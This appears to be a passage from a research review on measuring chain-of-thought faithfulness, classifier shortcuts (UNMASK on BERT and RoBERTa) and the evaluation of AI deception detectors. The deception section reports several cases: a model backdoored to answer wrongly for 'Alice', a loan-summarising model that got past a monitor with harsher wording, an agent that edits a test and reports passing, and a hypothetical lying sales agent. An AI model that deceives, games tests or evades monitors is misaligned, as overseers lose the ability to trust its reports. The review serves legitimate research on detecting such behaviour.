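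All five kinds of hint pass the 10.8 threshold, although the grader hint passes only narrowly, at 12.7. The test also treats the traces as independent, but Young's data repeat the same 498 questions many times, so the grader result is less secure than it looks. The sycophancy result is safe because its disagreements split 883 to 2.

### Swapping the reference labels

Young reports neither F1 nor specificity, but both can be calculated from the same four counts. The figures in this table were calculated for this report. In the first row, Sonnet's labels are the reference and the pipeline is the classifier being tested. In the second, the roles are swapped.

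| Reference | Classifier scored | Recall | Specificity | F1 | F1 of always yes | g-mean² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet | Pipeline | 0.998 | 0.058 | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.058 |
| Pipeline | Sonnet | 0.554 | 0.964 | 0.712 | 0.986 | 0.534 |

Measured against Sonnet's labels, the pipeline has 1,095 true positives, 883 false positives and 2 false negatives. Its F1 is 2,190 / (2,190 + 883 + 2) = 0.712, only 0.011 above the score of a classifier that labels every case positive. It correctly labels only 54 of the 937 negatives, so its specificity is 0.058. By this standard, the pipeline has the same fault as the GPT-5.2 monitors that nearly always predicted a stop.

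When the pipeline becomes the reference, the 883 false positives become false negatives and the 2 false negatives become false positives. F1 stays at 0.712 because it adds the two kinds of error together. Specificity rises sharply to 0.964, because Sonnet flags only 2 of the 56 traces that the pipeline labelled negative. With so few negatives, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.99. Sonnet's recall is low by this standard, since it misses 45% of the traces that the pipeline labelled as admissions.

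The counts show a large difference in how readily the classifiers label traces yes, which F1 hides, but they cannot show which classifier is biased. If the true rate of admission is 54%, the pipeline labels traces yes far too often, and if it is 97%, Sonnet does so far too rarely. Both may also be right, if the pipeline's labels mean "mentions the hint" and Sonnet's mean "depends on the hint", or both may be wrong on many traces. The same four numbers fit all of these possibilities. Methods for estimating accuracy from agreement need further assumptions about how the classifiers' errors are related.

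An independent estimate of the base rate, for example from human labels for a sample, would narrow this down by giving an upper bound on the pipeline's specificity. Young considered it infeasible for people to label all 10,276 traces but recommends labelling a subset. The 885 sycophancy traces on which the classifiers disagree would be a good place to start, but estimating the base rate would also require a sample of the other traces.

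### Rankings that change with the method

The gap between the pipeline's and Sonnet's admission rates varies enough across models to change their ranking, so researchers can't use the two classifiers interchangeably to compare models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the pipeline, with an admission rate of 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth under the pipeline (71.9%) to third under Sonnet (81.0%). The rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 would mean identical rankings, is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these reversals.

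A model's rank also depends on which hints changed its answers. Sonnet classified Qwen3.5-27B as admitting the grader hint in 96.4% of cases and the professor's hint in only 24.2%. The overall rates count every trace equally, so a hint that changed many of a model's answers has more influence on its score. Young also gives averages that weight the five hints equally. In those, Qwen3.5-27B ranks third instead of seventh with the same classifier. The leading model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, stays first, but its rate falls from 89.9% to 74.6%.

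### Testing automatic measures against human labels

Angdembay and colleagues did have human labels, and used them to test a language-model judge and several automatic measures of faithfulness. The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which built a benchmark from the reasoning of four models on logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each trace independently, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure. The team discarded any that remained unresolved.

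Cohen's kappa between the experts ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across subjects. These figures measure agreement after discussion, so they are weak evidence of how often two people would agree on a first reading. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning. The experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or an explanation that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, so their labels are careful reference labels rather than ground truth.

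One common automatic measure deletes the steps of a chain of thought one at a time and records how much the probability of the model's answer changes:

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer | full reasoning) − P(answer | reasoning without step i)|

The sum runs over all T steps. A high score is meant to indicate faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on the steps. Against the human labels, this measure had an AUROC of 0.349, so it tended to rank unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that when a model can solve a problem, it easily fills in a missing step, so deleting one changes little. A model that argues towards an answer it could not otherwise reach may depend more on its exact text. The measure would then track how much the answer depends on the text, which is different from what the human labels describe.

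The results also depend on whether the model's answer was right:

| Signal of unfaithfulness | AUROC, all answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step deletion, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Step deletion, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Assuming that every wrong answer came with unfaithful reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.696, which was at least as good as any of the automatic measures, and only the judge did better. On wrong answers, none of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance. Even on right answers, the count of unsupported steps mostly reflected length, since longer traces have more steps of every kind. When Angdembay and colleagues used the share of unsupported steps instead, the signal disappeared.

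About 69% of the reasoning that the experts labelled unfaithful led to a wrong answer, compared with 52% in an earlier version of the data set. The 69% may be partly due to experts looking harder for faults in the reasoning when they could see that the answer was wrong. But the answers in each column of the table are either all right or all wrong, so the judge's score of 0.679 on wrong answers must come from something other than whether the answer is right.

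Human labels need checking too. Angdembay and colleagues found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. They worked out the correct meaning by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the benchmark's maintainers later corrected the documentation. Anyone who relied on the original version would have concluded that automatic measures work on wrong answers and fail on right ones.

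These results matter for Young's study because every hint there pointed to a wrong option. Apart from a few errors in the exam's answer key, all 10,276 answers are therefore wrong, and the judge agreed least with human readers on wrong answers. Sonnet is a different model and received a different definition, so the 0.679 does not apply to it. That result is still a reason not to assume Sonnet is correct just because it is the stricter classifier.

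### One fixed definition or a range of results

Young recommends that researchers apply at least two classifiers and report the range, for example "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency". A range shows which conclusions depend on the choice of classifier. Under either of the two main classifiers, about four in five answers moved by the grader hint included an admission, but for the professor's hint the figure was 54% under one and 97% under the other. Labelling all the traces with Sonnet cost only $48.99.

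The argument for one fixed definition is that comparing models, or years, requires using the same measure for each. The ends of a range that runs from dependence on the hint to mention of it answer different questions, so the range doesn't express uncertainty about a single quantity, and the true answer to either question may lie outside it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose that researchers name the property they claim to measure and state whether each step in the argument is supported, unsupported or assumed. In one of their tests, a monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's hint had changed from answers it had not. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning had helped.

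A fixed definition also has to be hard to exploit. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that if researchers count mentions only where a cue changed the answer, a model can get a perfect score by repeating its entire prompt. They therefore include cues that had no effect and measure whether explanations mention the influential cues more often than the others. Young's experiment has about 19,600 runs with a text hint that did not meet the test for influence, and many of them could be used for this comparison.

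Siegel and colleagues used measures of this kind to compare 75 models and found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations. Young found almost no relation between size and admission rate across twelve models. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and measures, so we can't tell which difference explains the different results.

Fixing the definition would not make the labels stable. The panel and Sonnet had the same instructions and still disagreed on 722 traces. Mohammad and colleagues found that random variation between runs caused more than 80% of the instability in the faithfulness detectors they tested, and changes to the material caused the rest. Young's range, which is 74.8% to 94.8% for DeepSeek-R1, does not include variation from repeated runs or changes in the hints. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for the same model in 2025, with less explicit hints, a different prompt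 and possibly a different version of the model.

The two proposals are compatible if researchers fix the definition first and then vary the classifier. Young's panel never judged the traces that matched a keyword. If the panel labelled all 10,276 traces under the "load-bearing" instructions, using the same excerpts as Sonnet, the range between their results would reflect only disagreement about dependence on the hint. A separate pair of classifiers could measure disagreement about whether the traces mention the hint. For the 883 sycophancy traces that only the pipeline accepted, the panel's labels would show how much of the conflict comes from the definition and how much from the choice of judge.

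## A search for the shortcuts that text classifiers use

Young's classifiers disagreed about the labels themselves. Many ordinary text tasks already have human-labelled examples, but no record of why a classifier gives the labels it does. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for those reasons. Its program proposes surface features that a classifier might be using, edits each one out of real examples and measures how the classifier's output changes.

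They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers turn into classifiers by training them on labelled examples. They chose these models because earlier research had established some of the shortcuts they use, so the search's results could be partly checked against known answers. One main task used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier labels a pair "entailment" if the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), "contradiction" if the first contradicts the second, and "neutral" if it does neither. The other main task used CivilComments, with about 269,000 online comments for training, which people had labelled toxic or not toxic.

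### From hundreds of candidates to ten features

GPT-4o receives 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes patterns that recur in the text but that the task doesn't require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. For example, one line returns true if the hypothesis contains "no", "never", "not" or a similar word. The program can then use the code to look for the pattern in every example and later confirm that an edit has removed it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, GPT-4o repairs faulty lines, and the program merges near-duplicates. These steps cut 625 candidates to 172 for the sentence pairs and 1,695 to 223 for the comments.

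The program then uses the odds ratio to find features associated with a particular label. Suppose 60 of 100 comments with a feature are toxic, and 30 of 100 without it are. The odds of being toxic are 60/40 = 1.5 with the feature and 30/70, or about 0.43, without it, so the odds ratio is 3.5. To pass, a feature must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant association with the label, both in the examples used for the search and in a set held back for confirmation. The program scores the features that pass and keeps ten per task.

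An association between a feature and a label does not show that the classifier uses the feature. A screening step therefore uses examples where the feature points to the wrong label, such as a hypothesis that contains "never" but does not contradict its premise. If the classifier predicts contradiction more often for these than for examples without "never", it may be relying on the word. All ten features passed this step for both tasks and both classifiers. But the examples with "never" may have something else in common, so the program also needs an experiment.

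### Removing a feature and keeping the label

The experiment uses counterfactual edits, which show how the classifier would have scored the same text without the feature. GPT-4o removes the feature from an example with as few changes as it can while preserving the true label. The code checks that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new text without seeing the original label, and the program accepts the edit only if the two labels match. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

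The classifier scores both versions, and the program computes the difference:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

Here "label" means the label that the feature goes with, so a negative Δp means that removing the feature made the classifier less confident in that label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as a cause if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an average difference that large. Marioriyad and colleagues used the same reasoning when they swapped the dates on two texts. If only one thing differs between two inputs, that thing must explain any difference in the output.

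### What drove BERT and RoBERTa

On the sentence pairs, the edits confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model. Five of the ten show the range:

| Feature | Goes with | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Confirmed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
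| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The feature with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier uses it. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it. The feature is rare, so the test had only 27 edited pairs. The drop of 7.4 points was almost as large as the 7.9-point drop for negation words, which had 421 pairs and were counted as a cause. The researchers estimate that the test had a power of 0.34, so it would miss a real effect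 of this size about two times in three, and "undecided" would be a fairer verdict than "not used".

Comparing the two classifiers gives better evidence, because both scored the same edited texts. For three of the contradiction features, BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points on average, while RoBERTa's changed by less than 3 points.

A feature can affect a classifier's probabilities but rarely decide its label. The edits confirmed that word overlap affects both BERT and RoBERTa, but it seldom determines RoBERTa's answer. HANS, a separate test set, contains pairs of sentences that share their words although the second doesn't follow from the first, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". On pairs of this general kind, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%.

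On the comments, all ten features passed for both classifiers, and the effects were much larger. In one BERT run, the probability of "toxic" fell by 43 points when the edits removed religious terms, 49 points for sexual-orientation terms and 67 points for insults such as "idiot". These figures are upper limits for each feature, because the edits removed every listed feature in a comment at once, such as both a racial term and an insult. In a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others, every feature except interjections still passed for BERT.

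The edits can show that a feature drives the classifier's decisions, but not that it is a shortcut. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to "idiot" may be working correctly. Mentioning a religion or sexual orientation does not make a comment toxic, so a classifier that responds to the mention is using a shortcut. Somebody has to judge each feature, because the statistics are the same whether or not it is a shortcut.

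The researchers also used the features to retrain the classifiers on balanced groups of examples. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on the group of comments it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work that relied on people to label the identities had reached 70.1%. Another retraining method reduced the influence of identity terms. For all eight identity groups, the resulting classifier was more accurate on non-toxic comments (higher specificity) but less accurate on toxic ones (lower recall) than versions that used features from simpler searches.

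### An audit of 100 edits

All these results depend on the quality of the edits. A graduate-level reviewer read 100 accepted edits, five for each of the 20 features, and judged that 94 preserved the true label and 98 properly removed the feature. Only one person reviewed the edits, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

The edits left the correct label unchanged in 49 of the 50 comments but only 45 of the 50 sentence pairs. The edited pairs all started with the label associated with the feature. If one edit in ten changed the correct label, a perfect classifier's average probability for the old label could fall by up to 10 points even if it used no shortcut. The drops on sentence pairs were only 7 to 15 points, so changed labels could explain much of them. On comments, changed labels could explain only about 2 points of drops that ranged from 24 to 67.

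This is a worst case, since the five failures were borderline. In some, the edit softened the wording, for example from "never" to "rarely", and a lenient reader would have passed all 50. For three features, the edits also changed RoBERTa's output only slightly. This suggests that those edits mostly kept the label, because a real change in meaning should have changed RoBERTa's output too.

Ravuru and Srivastava report a lower figure, 80.3%, for Qwen3-32B's ability to judge labels. They tested it on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them. Each pair has 100 human labels, sometimes split almost evenly, so the "correct" label may be the choice of a slim majority. Qwen3-32B judged all three possible labels for each pair. It accepted the majority's label in 72.7% of cases and rejected the other two in 84.1%, for an average of (72.7 + 2 × 84.1) / 3 = 80.3%. A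 model that rejected every label would score 66.7%. The audit instead measured how many edits were sound after Qwen3-32B had filtered them, and most of the original examples were less ambiguous.

The audit figure for removal depends on how the feature is defined. The researchers' sample edit removes "neither" and "no one" from a hypothesis about temples in Nepal but adds "cannot". The code records the negation as removed because its word list contains "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, the edit did not remove what BERT responds to, and the measured effect would be too small.

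### One comment, edited and scored again

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that gave the comment "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic. The comment is harmless, so the flag is a false positive, and the likely cause is the identity term "gay". Replacing "gay" with "straight" leaves the comment harmless, but the classifier gave the edited version only a 2% probability of being toxic.

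Other results were possible, and each would have meant something different. The last three scores here are invented:

| Score after the edit | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| 2% (the actual result) | The word "gay" drove the flag in this sentence. |
| 60% | The word raised the score, but the rest of the sentence is enough for a flag at a 50% threshold. |
| 98% | The classifier did not need the word. Something else drove the flag, or the replacement has the same effect. |
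| 99% | The word slightly lowered the score, or the edit added something that the classifier associates with toxicity. |

The replacement word determines what the edit tests. Swapping "gay" for "straight" tests only the word "gay", because "straight" is also a term for sexual orientation. Replacing "gay" with "tall" would test whether any mention of sexual orientation raises the score.

If the comment had been an insult aimed at gay people, a drop to 2% after an edit that kept it insulting would have shown that the classifier gave the right label for the wrong reason. UNMASK averages over many comments because any single one may be unusual.

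Garg and colleagues trace the fault to the training data, where words like "gay" occur relatively often in toxic comments. Deployed systems had the same problem. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), the first version of the Perspective toxicity classifier often gave high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay" or "transgender". Its developers built a later version to reduce this bias, and it did, but some bias remained.

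### What the edits assume

The search can find a shortcut only if it is proposed as a candidate. UNMASK considers only features that fit in a line of code, which excludes topic and style. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) conjectures that toxicity classifiers also react to indirect references to identity. A comment about a mosque might be an example, and a list of religious groups would miss it. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, one subset produced 95 candidates and no significant feature. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the subset has no shortcuts or only shortcuts that their code can't express. The search succeeded on MNLI, but that test was easier than it looks because GPT-4o's training text probably included papers about MNLI's well-known shortcuts.

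Investigators who already suspect a particular shortcut can skip the search. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, asked six newer language models to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and added a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". When the stated opinion was usually wrong, the models' average AUROC was 0.113, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Averaging each model's answers over versions with different opinions raised it to 0.609. The opinions had largely determined the models' judgements, and with their influence averaged out, the models could barely tell right solutions from wrong ones.

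A second assumption is that the edit changes nothing else that matters. It fails if the edit changes the true label. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a classifier should score them differently.

The editor may also make changes that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a reward model, which scores the quality of a text. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to change whether they began with one. When GPT-4o removed the initial vowel from one review, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the typos stayed corrected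 and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel had no effect. This method works if the editor's unrequested changes are similar in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature.

UNMASK compares the original with a single rewrite, so other changes made during rewriting could affect the result. Its originals also come from the classifiers' training data, so BERT might be more confident about a text it was trained on than about any rewrite of that text. A second rewrite that put the feature back would control for both problems. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler control for edited images. It runs an image through the editor without removing anything and checks whether the model's answer changes.

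Removing one feature at a time also works only if nothing left in the text is enough to trigger the flag by itself. If two features are each enough, removing either one changes nothing, and the test misses both. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit but is refused a loan because she is a woman, before anyone checks her credit. She would still be refused if only her gender were different, because she would then fail the credit check, and improving only her credit would not help because she would be refused before the check.

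This problem complicates UNMASK's result for film reviews. The researchers expected words such as "terrible" not to count as shortcuts, because they express the opinion that the label records. Consistent with this, they found no causes among the 13 features they could test with edits, and the average changes were below 1 point. But each edit had to keep a negative review negative, so other words still expressed the disapproval. BERT may rely heavily on words that express disapproval without needing any particular one.

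Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same problem for the internal parts of neural networks and recommends adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. For the toxicity classifier, that would mean inserting "gay" into harmless comments that contain no other suspected feature. This would detect a feature that is enough by itself to get a comment flagged. Removal already detects two features that work only together, because the comment is no longer flagged once either is removed. But if a comment contains two such pairs and either pair is enough to get it flagged, both tests can miss all four features. Finding them would require editing several features at once, and ten features have 1,023 possible combinations.

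## Deception detectors and the other explanations for a false statement

A person can usually tell whether a comment is toxic by reading it, but reading a model's trace is not enough to tell whether a false statement was deceptive, because the trace does not record the model's goal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors is a lack of examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Testing a detector requires such examples, and too few exist for strategic deception, where a system misleads in pursuit of a goal. They focus on this kind because developers have other ways to deal with the rest. Flattery, for instance, shows up in ordinary behavioural tests, and further training can reduce it, but a system that deceives strategically might behave well whenever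 someone tests it.

### Four other explanations

Misleading behaviour can be a conditioned reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against an opponent who had caught on. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to deceive its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to a learned habit.

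Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It probably learned a response to the name and has no plan to make Alice believe anything. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications, is harder to classify. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model began describing applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or training may just have reinforced a harsher tone for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they would want experiments before labelling the behaviour.

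**Role-play.** MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The president asks whether everything is secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. MASK's procedure would label the answer dishonest, but the model didn't deceive anyone if it was writing fiction that the user had asked for.

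Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts looked like ones from real use. The larger and newer models judged most of MASK much less plausible than a set of prompts from real applications. This is only suggestive, because the question itself may have raised doubts that did not arise while the models were playing the part.

Instructions can have a similar effect even when they don't give the model a character to play. Prompts in an early version of another data set contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. This was probably an attempt to refuse while following the one-letter instruction, since a model trying to fool the user would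 be unlikely to say so. However, a clumsy attempt at deception might look the same.

**A changed belief.** Many data sets establish what a model believes in one setting and count a contradiction in another as a lie, which works only if the belief stays the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which looks like a lie. But it usually still claimed to be Qwen after they told it that it could stop role-playing. The same sentence almost always made it drop a character from MASK, and it also made Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen when the system prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen, without asking it to pretend, probably changed what it believed, in which case its answer was honest.

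Here, saying that a model believes something means that attributing this belief to it best predicts its behaviour. Observers can be fairly sure what an animal wants, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. They are often unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes, and in a plain conversation its statements are its only actions.

A false statement may be a plain error, in which the model repeats something false from its training data or misreads a document. The usual check is to ask the same question in a neutral setting and see whether the model answers correctly. The Qwen experiment shows the limit of this check, because a correct answer in the neutral setting does not rule out an error in the original one.

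### How label quality changes a detector's score

The labels can also be wrong about what the model said. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits that they do, but invents a pest-control company and claims that the problem is confined to areas away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model was truthful about the staff knowing, so it labels the answer honest. Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole transcripts instead, and it often found lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. When the researchers read the transcripts on which the two disagreed, they frequently agreed with the judge. MASK's makers mostly use it to compare how honest different models are, and these errors matter less for that purpose than for testing a detector.

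People don't always agree on these labels either. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had AI agents play *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors mislead the other players. Human coders who labelled the agents' utterances agreed with each other 73% of the time. Gemini's labels matched the humans' 86% of the time and ChatGPT's 64%. None of these figures is corrected for chance agreement.

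Research on human lies has a much longer record, and it gives some idea of how much a detector's measured accuracy can depend on the source of the labels. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that detect lies in what people write or say. Pooled accuracy was 74.4% where half the statements were lies. Only 36 reports (12.46%) had verifiable ground truth, for example because participants described an object that the researchers could look at. In 38.06%, the researchers told participants to lie or be truthful but could not check the individual statements. Another 25.95% inferred the labels, for example from a court's decision or a reader's impression.

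| Source of the labels | Predicted accuracy | Difference from verifiable labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable | 82.2% | |
| Assigned to participants, not verifiable | 87.9% | +5.7 points |
| Directly inferred, such as from court decisions | 77.0% | −5.2 points |
| Indirectly inferred, such as from readers' impressions | 12.8% | −69.4 points |

These predictions adjust for other differences between the studies, such as the kind of classifier. Accuracy was lower with inferred labels, as expected if many of them are wrong. More surprisingly, it was higher with labels that nobody could verify. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie may make liars and truth-tellers easier to tell apart than they are in real deception.

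A classifier may separate honest statements from deceptive ones by differences that have little to do with lying. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and paid crowd workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier can score well on this collection by telling the two groups of writers apart.

The last row of the table needs particular caution. Random labels would pull accuracy on balanced data towards 50%, so label noise alone cannot explain 12.8%. Nearly all the indirectly inferred labels came from text found online, and Loconte and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. The other differences in the table are also associations across studies, not experimental results. The review excluded lies told by language models, so its numbers do not carry over to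 AI systems, but the most common way to get an AI system to lie is also to assign it the task of lying.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to get better examples or to do without them. They think each is useful but none removes the problem.

A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, which will often involve one. But the label still depends on what the model believes, and somebody has to decide whether a line spoken in character counts. *AgentDecept* (2026) labels the records of tool-using agents without considering their beliefs or intentions. Its auditor labels a report deceptive if the report materially misleads the user about what the agent did, and must cite evidence from the log. An agent that fails and says so is not deceptive.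 These labels are far easier to check than labels of intent, but an agent that misread its own results could receive the same label as one that set out to mislead.

Labels can also come from the chain of thought. A model that writes out its intention to deceive provides a very clear example of deception, but every deceptive answer without such a statement gets the label "honest". A detector that only recognises talk of deceiving would therefore get a perfect score. In 2025, Smith and colleagues considered these labels sound for the models of the time, which needed written reasoning for any complicated plan. The labels become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

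Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. One way to implant the belief is to train the model on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true. This doesn't always work, so researchers must test whether the model holds the belief, just as they would with an ordinary model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't test for it by questioning the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

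Agents doing tasks are a fourth source, because their actions can contradict their statements. An agent that edits a test and then reports that the code passed provides better evidence than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But an action in a realistic task has more possible causes, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks at all.

Finally, a detector that learned from simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception. The detector in *Rift* (2026), which reads a model's internal activity, separated simple lies from truthful answers perfectly. The paper acknowledges the objection that the researchers had told the model which false answer to give. So they also had it invent its own lies, and the separation stayed perfect, even when they told the model to make its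 lies sound natural. But a prompt still asked for each lie, so the detector could be responding to the instruction. The measured signal was also stronger for concealed lies, and *Rift* notes that the longer prompt may explain this.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game in which lying helps, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector gives useful information. The researchers would still have to vary the game, because in a game like *Among Us* a detector could succeed just by identifying who has the role that requires lying.

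### Testing the explanations against each other

A single false statement rarely settles which explanation is right, but an investigator can change the scenario and see whether the statement changes too. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of research on deception by language models, recommends varying the incentives and the oversight for this purpose. *Model Incrimination* (2026) tested a two-step version on six scenarios in which agents did something worrying. Its researchers first read the chain of thought for possible explanations and then changed the scenario to test them. In more detail, the procedure is:

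1. List the possible explanations, including the dull ones.
2. Write down what each one predicts if some feature of the scenario changes.
3. Choose a change for which the predictions differ.
4. Run both versions many times, and read some traces to check that the model understood the change as intended.
5. Revise the probabilities and, if necessary, the list, then repeat.

Writing the predictions down before the run makes it harder to fit them to the result afterwards. For a false statement, they might look like this:

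| Explanation | Remove the reason to mislead | Tell the model that the listener knows the truth | Tell the model to drop its role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic deception | Statement stops | Statement stops or changes | Statement probably continues |
| Conditioned reflex | Continues if the trigger remains | Continues | Continues |
| Role-play | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Stops |
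| Changed belief | Continues | Probably continues | Continues |
| Plain error | Continues | Probably continues | Continues |

No single column separates all five explanations. The last column separates role-play from deception but not deception from error, so an investigator would need at least two of these changes.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI sales agent tells a customer that a lamp is in stock, although the stock list it has just read shows none. The agent's instructions describe it as a keen salesman who earns a commission on every sale. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only deception, role-play and error as explanations, with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. All numbers in this example are invented.

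Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation. Multiply its old probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and divide by the sum of these products over all the explanations:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) / sum of the products

The first piece of evidence is the false statement, which is likely under all three explanations, with likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.18, 0.36 and 0.32, which add up to 0.86. Dividing each product by 0.86 gives 0.21, 0.42 and 0.37, so the probabilities have barely changed. The statement does not help distinguish deception from role-play, because it is equally likely under both.

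Now the investigator removes the commission, and the agent correctly reports that the lamp is out of stock. A deceiver would probably do this once it had nothing to gain (probability 0.8). A model playing a keen salesman might or might not (0.5). A model that misreads stock lists would probably misread this one again, so a correct report is unlikely (0.1).

| | Deception | Role-play | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
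| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of the false statement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the statement | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of the correct report without commission | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The second test nearly rules out error as an explanation and doubles the probability of deception, but role-play is still slightly more likely. A developer who labelled this trace "deceptive" would have a 60% chance of being wrong.

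The investigator could restore the commission and, after the false statement, tell the agent to stop playing the salesman. Suppose the chance that the agent keeps to its claim is 0.8 under deception, 0.1 under role-play and 0.9 under error. If it keeps to the claim, the probabilities become 0.71 for deception, 0.11 for role-play and 0.18 for error. If it corrects itself, they become 0.15, 0.83 and 0.02. The probability of error partly recovers in the first case because a mistaken agent would also stand by its claim.

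### A false "no" from DeepSeek R1

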